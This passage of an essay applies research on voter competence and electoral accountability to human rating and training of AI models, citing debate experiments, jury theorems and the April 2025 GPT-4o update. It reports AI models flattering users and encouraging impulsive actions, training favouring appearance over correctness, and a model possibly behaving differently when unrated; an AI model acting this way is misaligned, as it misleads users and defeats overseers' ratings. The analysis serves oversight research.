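That explanation also implies that reasons help only listeners who can follow them. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared students with high and low math scores. An exchange of reasons brought the weaker students up to the level of the stronger ones. But even with reasons to consider, both groups did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and hard problems are the ones supervisors of AI most need help with.

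Adding an opposing adviser does not always improve people's decisions either. In an experiment where misreporting was costly, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari found that people decided no better with two advisers who had conflicting interests than with one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an early test of debate with human judges. Debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge and quote from it, which gave the judge something to check. When the debaters were people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. Advisers arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time.

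When AI models took these roles, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI adviser. The models quoted less than half as much evidence as people did and often repeated themselves. They were also poor at defending wrong answers, which made relying on a single adviser look safer than it would be with a more persuasive model.

Current models argue far better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested one without giving it a hidden text to quote. The study covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of about 100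 words, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Another group heard from a single copy of the model, assigned to defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Lupia and McCubbins's model predicts this failure, because an adviser equally likely to defend the truth or a falsehood has a c of 50%.

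The case for debate is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. After the advice, the two groups were only 9 points apart. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each, and with so few people, chance could easily produce such a gap. A judge who is right 58% of the time is also not much more accurate than a coin toss. On a related subject that the debate had not covered, people's accuracy rose by 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

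AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

Critiques are more useful when the rater can verify them. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticize computer code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. A programmer can often settle whether a bug is real by running the code. Most raters have no comparable way to test a critique of medical advice, so they must judge whether the critic sounds trustworthy.

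Developers can give raters other ways to check. In the experiments for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debaters had to cite reference sources, and judges could question either side. A company could also have experts check a random share of critiques and penalize the critic in training for each false one. If an undetected falsehood gains the critic g and a detected one costs it F, and experts check a share q, lying loses on average when

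qF > (1 − q)g

If the experts check 5% of critiques and recognize every falsehood they check, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. If they miss half of those falsehoods, it must be about 39 times the gain.

Raters would also need a reason to believe that the checks work. Nyhan's experiments suggest that a label such as "verified" may have little effect, whereas Boudreau and McCubbins explained the penalties to their participants and quizzed them on the rules. Raters could see the critic's record on similar questions, such as "experts confirmed 46 of the last 50 faults it reported", and practice on a few critiques that experts had already checked for accuracy.

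## What happens when many judgments are combined

Elections and AI companies combine thousands or millions of judgments. Individual mistakes cancel out only if people make different ones. Defenders of ordinary voters have long argued that the mistakes do cancel out. If so, a company could learn which of two responses is better even from raters who mostly can't tell.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

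The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
- **Independence:** knowing that one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

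If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are more likely to be wrong, and the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

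Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but people who have all read the same misleading report will still tend to make the same mistake. We could instead assume only that votes are independent among people who have seen the same evidence. This assumption is more plausible, but it makes the competence condition implausible, because most people who see misleading evidence will be wrong. Dietrich (2008) argues that no interpretation of probability justifies both conditions at once.

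A later version of the theorem allows for the possibility that evidence sometimes misleads most people. In that version, a very large group is right about as often as the evidence and other shared influences favor the truth, because adding voters cancels out individual errors but not shared ones.

### Random errors and shared errors

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made a similar argument about public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). Many people answer polls carelessly, but if their errors are random, the errors cancel out and the total still reflects what the public wants. Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), calls this and the jury theorem the only two theoretical defenses of collective opinion to have succeeded in recent years. He adds that there was little direct evidence that either describes what happens when real opinions are combined.

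*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) examined 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. When it did move, the change usually followed a war, a recession or some other event that could reasonably have caused it.

The totals would be this stable if people's errors were random, but also if most people made the same error every time. Page and Shapiro found that experts and commentators in the news were associated with large shifts in opinion, and they warned that the news might be systematically biased. Errors that people pick up from the same broadcasts will not cancel out when their judgments are combined.

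The difference matters just as much for ratings of AI. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a better answer, A, with a longer but worse one, B. Only 100 of them can tell that A is better, and the other 900 guess. If the 900 guess at random, A will get about 550 votes (100 + 450) and almost surely win. Althaus quotes the political scientists Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson, who in 2002 called this kind of result the "miracle" of aggregation, in which the most capable citizens have the dominant influence because the others' errors cancel.

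Now suppose the 900 are drawn to length and pick B 60% of the time. A can expect only 100 + 360 votes, or 460, and loses. Adding more raters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more certain:

| | The others guess at random | The others pick B 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected share of votes | 55% | 46% |
| Chance that A wins with 100 raters | 83% | 17% |
| Chance that A wins with 1,000 raters | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
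| A's reward score minus B's | +0.20 | −0.16 |

The last row converts the vote shares into gaps between Bradley–Terry scores. A 46% share gives ln(0.46/0.54), or about −0.16. This gap is small but has the wrong sign, so training on it would make answers like B more likely.

A much weaker attraction to length would be enough to reverse the result. If a share k of raters recognize the better answer, A loses once the others pick B more often than

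1 / (2(1 − k))

A's chance of winning is about 56% when k is 10% and about 71% when k is 30%. If at least half the raters recognize A, it cannot lose.

Real raters' preferences can be far stronger than 56%, though they don't always favor length. Raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments strongly favored lists but disliked padding. Collecting more votes will not reveal a preference that raters share, so a company has to measure which features attract its own raters.

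### How informed voters would have chosen

Political scientists have tried to measure how much voter error remains in the results of real elections. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) tested whether cues let uninformed people vote as if they were informed or, failing that, whether their mistakes cancel out across the electorate.

He used surveys from the six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to estimate how the best-informed respondents' votes varied with characteristics such as income, religion and region. He then predicted how each respondent would have voted if they had been as well informed as that group.

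Bartels found that an individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from the probability predicted if that person were fully informed. These errors partly cancelled out when votes were added up, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels put actual choices about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

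Althaus applied the same kind of estimate to opinions on policy. He found that polls can reflect some groups' views more than others' because knowledge is spread unevenly across society. An informed public would look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

These estimates assume that a poorly informed person who learned more would come to vote like a well-informed person of the same age, income and religion. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament and values, which could explain their votes. The statistical method also readily produces false positives. When researchers replace political knowledge with the number of adults in the respondent's household, the model still fits significantly better in three of the five elections from 1992 to 2008, although household size should have little to do with how people vote. Giving people information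 is a more direct test. The Metaketa trials did this and detected no effect on votes, but they supplied far fewer facts than Bartels's "fully informed" voter would know.

There is also some doubt about what being fully informed should mean. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who includes what people would know if they could experience the results of each choice before making it. No survey can supply that knowledge, but hindsight simulation is meant to give raters of AI something close to it.

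An AI company could run an experiment to measure how far its raters' combined choices are from informed ones. It would give a randomly chosen half of the raters an expert's verified notes on each pair of responses, then compare their choices with the other half's. This would avoid Bartels's main assumption, that knowledgeable people resemble everyone else.

### How often leaderboard voters are right

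Mathematical questions offer a rough check on the competence of people who vote on AI responses. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 votes cast on Arena between April and July 2025. Two AI models marked the responses to questions with a definite answer, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two markers agreed. In 23% of these pairs, one response was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Their mistakes were on problems that needed precise calculation, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

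An average accuracy of 74% is well above 50%, but it does not guarantee that a larger group would do better. If every voter had an independent 74% chance of being right on every question, the majority in a group of 11 would be right 96% of the time. But the average would also be 74% if voters were right 90% of the time on 68% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A huge group would then get the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so it would be right 68% of the time, less often than one typical voter. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs.

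Voters also expressed preferences between responses of similar quality. When both answers to a math question were correct, they still picked a winner 56% of the time. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Some of these choices may reflect reasonable preferences about explanation or tone. Arbitrary choices will mostly cancel out, but choices that favor one company's usual style will raise its score.

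The overall ranking also depends on what people ask. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and ranked the models separately for each. The ranking for home maintenance was almost the same as the overall one, with a correlation above 0.93, but for data processing the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets. Jung and colleagues argue that a change in who votes could alter the rankings in the same way, but they did not measure this.

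### Experts and other raters

Few studies directly compare experts and non-experts rating the same AI responses, so the case for experts rests mostly on indirect evidence. Leaderboard voters picked a wrong answer, or failed to pick the right one, in about a quarter of the mathematical cases where it mattered. When responses were assertive, the paid raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors that the researchers found by checking carefully.

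The arithmetic behind the jury theorem shows why adding less competent people can reduce accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist judges answers about drug interactions correctly 90% of the time. If two people who are each right 60% of the time join the pharmacist and all three have an equal vote, the majority is right only 79% of the time. It would take about 40 people like the two newcomers, voting independently, to match the pharmacist alone. Even at $200 an hour, the pharmacist may be cheaper. If the 40 all tend to favor confident answers, the group may never match the pharmacist, no matter how many more people join it.

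Experts share errors too. Pharmacists who learned from the same outdated textbook will agree and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes diversity as valuable because people with different sources of information are less likely to make the same mistake. A company would gain more from a second pharmacist with different training than from one who studied in the same class as the first.

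### Who the raters are

Early models learned from very few people. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that most projects used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. Most of these people were English-speaking Americans between 25 and 34 with master's degrees. In one 2022 Anthropic project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in another project five people supplied half.

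Such concentration limits how much individual raters' quirks can cancel out. If five people each supply 10% of the ratings, the average is no more stable than one from 20 equally active people, however many others supply the rest. The figures above are now out of date, and companies that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback hear from far more people. But those people choose when to click, so even a large sample may not be representative.

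*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) shows how much raters differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from an older model without safety training, so that raters would see some plainly offensive ones.

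About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This measure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different, and three people choosing at random from the five options would differ 96% of the time. On a stricter measure, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ratings of toxicity scored between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group of raters. So people agreed more than chance would produce, but not by much, even with others of the same sex, ethnicity or political leaning.

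Ratings also differed between groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a model of the odds of a higher rating, so they don't translate directly into points on the scale. Differences like these don't cancel out when one group supplies most of the ratings.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each response. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority verdicts. But majority voting also discards information, because a response that two people find harmless and one finds deeply offensive gets the same label as one that nobody minds.

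### Evidence or authority

Whether disagreement among raters is a fault in the data depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible purposes. Raters may stand in for the developers, judging as the developers would if they had time. They may supply evidence about a fact. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave.

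OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project mostly used raters as stand-ins for its researchers, who wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences. They also favored raters who agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers that year treated ratings more as evidence of which responses were helpful and harmless. They let raters interpret those terms for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

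If ratings are used as evidence about a fact, the raters' incompetence is a direct reason to doubt them. A rater who knows nothing about medicine adds little evidence about whether a dose is safe, so a company should look for raters who know more. The jury theorem applies only to this kind of question, because it assumes that one option is correct.

If raters have authority, their incompetence matters less. An ill-informed citizen's vote is still valid, and by the same reasoning a rater who represents the public need not prove expertise before helping to decide whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy. The important requirements are that the group is representative and that the company accepts its decisions. Removing raters who disagree with the developers would defeat the purpose of giving raters authority, and high agreement among the raters would not be a sign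 of quality.

Few raters have this kind of authority today, and Coyne argues that nobody gains it just by taking a job as a rater. Leaderboard voters and people who click thumbs buttons are self-selected, so they have a weak claim to represent anyone else. They do have a good claim to decide what they want for themselves, such as whether an assistant is chatty or formal with them.

Even that claim has limits. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment could decide what they needed from a television, but whether a television was 8K didn't depend on their opinion. A single overall rating of the chatbot combined the two questions. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing suitable raters for each. For example, a company could ask engineers whether a claim about a product is true and customers whether the explanation was clear.

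In political philosophy, David Estlund accepts that some citizens may judge better than others, but opposes giving them more power because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those left out could fairly object. This objection is much weaker against choosing expert raters for factual questions, because a company can test raters on questions with known answers, and people who fail a test on drug doses, for example, lose no right they had before.

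### Why voting theory does not apply directly

When people have authority and still disagree, a company needs a rule for combining their preferences, and social choice theory offers many. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory because developers already combine preferences, whether or not they think about how.

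The theory's most famous result is the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a method for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The method had to work for any set of rankings and always give a consistent result. It also had to rank A above B if everyone did, and to compare A and B using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

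Every practical method therefore gives something up, and different methods can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The method ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, which leaves B as the winner.

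If raters compared each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula would rank the options by total wins, so C would come first. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that earlier research had shown that preference-based training implicitly follows the Borda count. A company training on these 23 people's choices would therefore favor C over B, although most of the 23 prefer B, and perhaps without anyone at the company having decided that this was the right rule.

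However, Dai and Fleisig explain why results about elections can't be applied directly to training. Voters choose from a short, fixed list of candidates and can rank all of them. Raters see a tiny sample of the unlimited possible responses, and only a few raters see each one. An election has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated. A method could treat every recorded preference fairly and still score new responses inaccurately.

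Some of the theory's standards don't apply here. One common standard is that an option should win if most voters rank it first, but no rater ranks every possible response, and training doesn't pick a single winner. Other standards still apply, but in a different form. The rule that a unanimous preference should prevail becomes a rule about predictions: if everyone in the population would prefer A to B by more than some margin, A's score should exceed B's by that margin, even if no rater has seen either. Arrow's theorem is not about such predictions, so it can't settle whether preference-based training can treat people fairly.

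An assistant can also avoid choosing one side, which a presidential election can't. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting methods that select several answers, which the assistant could present together as a fair sample of opinion. But raters may not reward this. Jung and colleagues found 81 votes on political or historical disputes in which the voter picked a winner between a response that took a side and one that presented several views. The response with several views won 46%, too close to half to show a preference either way.

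## How being judged changes the one who is judged

Even judgments that are combined well can have bad effects, because the politicians or AI models being judged may change in response. Politicians plan for upcoming elections, and training shifts an AI model toward behavior that gets high ratings. A way of judging that is good at telling two candidates apart can therefore still make them behave worse.

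### Setting a standard for reelection

In *The Control of Politicians* (1973), the economist Robert Barro asked how far the threat of losing office can restrain a selfish politician. The voters in his model all want the same amount of public spending, but the officeholder profits from spending more, for example through favors from contractors. Voters set a spending limit and reelect the officeholder only if he or she stays within it.

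The officeholder can take as much as possible now and lose office, or take less and stay. Let M be the most an officeholder could take each year, s the salary in office, w the pay in an ordinary job, r the rate at which the officeholder discounts future income, and T the years between elections. To make staying worthwhile, voters have to let the officeholder take at least

M(1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s)e^(−rT)

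each year. If M is $100,000, the two jobs pay the same and r is 5%, four-year terms force voters to tolerate about $18,000 a year. Two-year terms cut that to $9,500. So does a better salary: paying $10,000 more than an ordinary job brings the four-year figure down to $9,900, though voters have to pay for the raise.

In the last term, voters can no longer threaten to deny the officeholder reelection, so the officeholder takes the full $100,000. John Ferejohn pointed out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) that this also undermines the threat in earlier terms. Voters who expect a bad last term won't reelect anyone to serve it, so the officeholder has no reason to hold back in the term before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn's model has no known last term, an assumption that fits parties better than individual politicians.

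Ferejohn also assumed that voters see only results, which depend on the officeholder's effort multiplied by conditions such as the world economy. The officeholder sees the conditions before deciding how hard to work. Voters reelect the officeholder if the results reach a set standard, so the officeholder does either just enough to reach it or nothing.

Suppose staying in office is worth 10 units of effort, and conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Meeting a standard of K takes K units of effort divided by the conditions, and the officeholder tries only if that is at most 10. Voters then get K(1 − K/10) on average. They get 1.6 from a standard of 2, because it is too low, and also from a standard of 8, because the officeholder usually doesn't try. The best standard is 5, which gives them 2.5. With that standard, they also vote out half of all incumbents,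 although every politician in the model is equally able.

However, Ferejohn's solution overlooked that the value of staying in office depends on how strict voters will be later. Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected this in a comment on the article. If politicians who lose never return, voters do better with a standard that starts high and becomes more lenient over time, because the prospect of easier elections later gives politicians more reason to work to stay in office now. In the simple case above, the chance of reelection rises from 50% at the first election towards about 68%.

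In Ferejohn's model, voters lose all control over the incumbent if each of them looks only at their own share of what the government provides. Suppose three voters demand 3, 2 and 2 in return for their votes. The incumbent needs two votes, so the voter who asked for 3 gets nothing and would do better to ask for 1. One of the others is then left out and has to ask for less too, and the bidding continues until nobody gets anything. Voters can avoid this by judging the government on its total performance. Ferejohn suggests that this may help explain why so many people seem to vote on the national economy rather than their own finances.

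### Why choosing well can weaken the threat

Voters in Ferejohn's model lose nothing by carrying out their threat, because all politicians are identical and a replacement will be exactly as good as the incumbent. Fearon showed that if politicians differ and the record contains even slight evidence about who will do better next time, a voter who looks ahead will follow that evidence. Such voters select the best candidate instead of sanctioning past conduct, so they would reelect the mayor who neglected the roads but is now the ablest candidate.

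Voters who care only about choosing able politicians still give incumbents some reason to work. They judge ability partly by results, so an incumbent can look more able by working harder. But the voting rule that is best for choosing able politicians is rarely the one that would make them work hardest.

Whether selection and sanctioning conflict also depends on how politicians differ. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) consider politicians who differ in whether they are tempted to shirk at all. In that case, voters who remove a politician for shirking both punish the shirking and get rid of someone prone to it, so the same vote serves sanctioning and selection.

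Real voters may not follow Fearon's logic. In *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (2012), Jonathan Woon tested it with a laboratory experiment in which voters could not observe what kind of politician the incumbent was. They should have used the incumbent's record only as evidence of this, but they showed a strong tendency to reward good results and punish bad ones. His further experiments suggested that people did this because the correct inference was difficult, and that they also had some desire to hold politicians to account. This apparent mistake could be useful, because a voter who punishes out of habit or principle makes a more credible threat than one who calculates.

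### Pandering, disaster relief and election-year budgets

Politicians may respond to being judged by doing what looks right to voters. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) modeled this in *Leadership and Pandering*. In their model, the president knows more than the public about which policy will work but can still choose the popular one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that voters think a tariff has a 70% chance of being the right policy. An able president always knows whether it is, and a less able one has information that is right 75% of the time. If both follow their information, the able president chooses the tariff 70% of the time and the less able one 60% of the time. Voters who started out 50% confident that the president is able will therefore become 54% confident after a tariff and 43% confident after a refusal. If they also give the challenger a 50% chance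 of being able, a president who refuses a harmful tariff loses the election, and so is tempted to impose it.

The temptation to pander disappears if the challenger's chance of being able is 40% or 60%, because the president then wins in the first case and loses in the second, whatever the decision. It also disappears if voters learn how the policy turned out before they vote, since a right decision raises their confidence in the president to 57% and a wrong one removes it. This fits the model's main result that presidents pander when the race is close and voters are unlikely to see the consequences in time. Pandering also limits itself to some extent, because voters learn less about ability from a popular decision once they expect everyone to make it.

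Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* weighs the benefits of elections against their dangers. Accountability lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it may also lead officials to pander and to neglect minorities. The paper's "judges" are officials who don't face reelection, so they have no reason to pander, but the public can't remove them for doing a bad job.

The best-known evidence that voters reward the wrong work comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compares American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to spend too little on preparedness.

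Even sensible voters can produce this pattern. A family that receives a relief check knows who sent it, but a family whose house stayed dry can't tell whether the new levee protected it or the storm was weak. Better reasoning wouldn't help the second family much unless it had evidence of whether the house would have flooded without the levee.

The evidence on election-year budgets is more mixed. It shows that a bias in how people judge does not guarantee that politicians can benefit from it. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1975 that if voters give the last year too much weight, governments can be expected to spend more just before elections. Ferejohn notes later work suggesting that these spending cycles may not occur if voters take account of economic constraints. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005) that deficits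 did tend to grow in election years, but that new democracies accounted for the pattern. In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (2008), they found no group of countries in which deficits helped incumbents win, and in established democracies deficits hurt their chances. Experienced voters may have learned to recognize the tactic, or to dislike debt.

### How better-informed voters can end up worse off

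*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) showed that more competent voters don't necessarily get better government, although all these examples suggest they would. The argument doesn't rely on pandering, because in the paper's models a worse policy never improves the incumbent's chances of reelection.

In their main case, a voter wants policy to be at 0 on a scale from left to right. The incumbent is either a moderate, who always chooses 0, or a right-wing extremist, whose ideal is 1. The challenger is either a moderate or a left-wing extremist, whose ideal is −1. Each has a 50% chance of being moderate, and the voter can't see which type they are. Everyone's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their own ideal. There are two terms with an election between them, and everyone gives the first term 80% of the weight and the second 20%. (The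 numbers are illustrative, but the structure and the formulas behind the results are theirs.)

1. Whoever wins the election faces no further one and will choose their own ideal. The voter therefore picks the candidate more likely to be moderate.
2. An informed voter sees the incumbent's policy. Anything other than 0 exposes an extremist, so a compromise wins no votes, and an extremist has to choose between 0 and 1.
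3. Choosing 1 costs the extremist nothing now but hands the next term to the challenger. The challenger will choose 0 or −1, for an average loss of 2.5, which counts for 0.5 at a weight of 20%. Choosing 0 wins reelection but costs 1 now, which counts for 0.8. The extremist therefore chooses 1 and loses the election.
4. An uninformed voter sees only how well life is going, which depends on policy and luck. Each small step towards the center now improves the extremist's chances a little, so the extremist compromises and chooses about 0.81.

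| | Informed voter | Uninformed voter |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist's policy in the first term | 1 | 0.81 |
| Voter's average loss in the first term | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Chance of an extremist in the second term | 25% | 44% |
| Voter's overall loss | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The informed voter is much better at selection but still worse off, because extremists react to what the voter knows. If extremists chose 0.81 regardless of what the voter knew, the informed voter's overall loss would be only 0.31, the lowest of all.

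The result reverses if the second term has a weight of 40%. An extremist facing an informed voter then cares enough about the future to imitate a moderate completely, and the voter's loss falls to 0.20, compared with 0.30 for an uninformed voter. Selection gets worse because the voter can no longer tell extremists from moderates, but the better policy in the first term outweighs this. With these ideals and odds, the extremist switches to complete imitation when the weight on the second term reaches 29%.

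Another of their models concerns how hard politicians work. If effort helps able politicians at least as much as others, voters are always better off not seeing it. Voters who see only the results can't separate effort from ability, so an incumbent can look more able by working harder. Extra work does little for the incumbent's reputation if voters can see it, because they allow for it when judging ability.

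Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also prove that there is almost always some irrational way of voting that would leave voters better off than rational voting. A rational voter's standard is already the best one for selection, so changing it slightly barely worsens selection. But the change also affects how the incumbent behaves, and a change in one direction or the other will make that behavior better for the voter. Even voters who blame incumbents for bad weather can be better off than rational voters. The proof covers cases in which extremists are far from the voter, moderates are rare and nobody cares much about the future.

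These proofs use simplified models of politicians, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita explicitly don't recommend voter ignorance. They argue that surveys and experiments on voters can't show whether elections work well, because that also depends on how politicians respond. This limit applies to much of the evidence for and against voters' competence, including the disputes over whether shark attacks and football results affect votes.

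### Ratings as a test and as a target

Choosing between two finished AI models is selection, and the comparison doesn't change the models. In this case, the ordinary intuition that more competent judges are better is correct. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that if politicians behave the same way whatever voters do, better information and reasoning never hurt voters. A company deciding which finished model to release should want the most competent raters it can get.

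Training on ratings resembles sanctioning, because it changes what the model does. Suppose raters score responses by the formula

rating = 0.8 × appearance + 0.2 × correctness

Appearance means anything that makes a response look good, such as confidence and layout. These raters are poor judges, but they may still choose well between finished models, because a developer who takes care to make a model accurate has often polished its answers too. Suppose appearance and correctness each follow a bell curve, vary equally across models, and have a correlation of 0.5. The higher-rated of two models will then be more correct about 73% of the time. Even with no correlation, the figure is 58%.

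Now suppose a developer trains a model on the same rating and has 10 units of improvement to divide between the two qualities. If each unit is as effective as the last, spending all 10 on appearance adds 8 points to the rating, and spending them on correctness adds 2. Diminishing returns don't change this much. If x units improve a quality by √x, the split that maximizes the rating satisfies

x / (10 − x) = (0.8 / 0.2)² = 16

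so appearance gets 9.4 units and correctness gets 0.6. Raters who gave the two qualities equal weight would produce an even split. The error in the rating is the same in both uses, but comparing two finished models can't make them worse, and training can.

Training also makes the rating a worse test of correctness. Appearance was useful evidence because it tended to accompany correctness. But if training has pushed some versions further towards appearance than others, the versions with higher ratings may be less correct. Similarly, when extremists imitate moderates in Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, the voter can no longer tell them apart. A measure tends to stop working once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

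If the political models carry over to AI, pandering should be worst when a user has a firm opinion and rates the answer before learning the truth. Raters' liking for agreement is consistent with this. Prevention should also go unrewarded. A user will probably give a thumbs-up to a coding assistant that repairs a crash, but won't notice anything if the assistant prevented the crash by writing an extra check.

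The comparison with politicians has limits. Barro's officeholder weighs this term's income against the next term's, and Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's extremist hides an aim and acts on it once reelected. A model in training doesn't have to intend anything. It also has no equivalent of a last term, when a politician loses the incentive to behave well, because what it learned remains after training ends. But it could still behave worse in use than in training if it has learned to respond differently when nobody is rating it.

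Developers can also change the rule far more easily than millions of voters can agree to change theirs. They can alter the weights in the formula, add a test of correctness, or return to the previous model if the new one turns out badly. They can take some questions, such as whether a claim is true, away from raters and give them to experts or programs, as a constitution gives some decisions to judges.

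One of Ferejohn's lessons applies almost unchanged to training on tasks that a program marks as pass or fail. In this kind of training, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always passes. Developers therefore have to choose problems of middling difficulty, much as Ferejohn's voters have to choose a middling standard.

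### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days is the clearest case of ratings affecting both training and selection. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on May 2.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each, the company tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

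Before launch, the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions. Staff who specialize in the model's behavior also talked to it, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

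OpenAI followed these favorable numbers despite its testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI had not fully appreciated how many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice.

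Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes might each have contributed to the sycophancy. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with each change left out, and neither account includes such a comparison.

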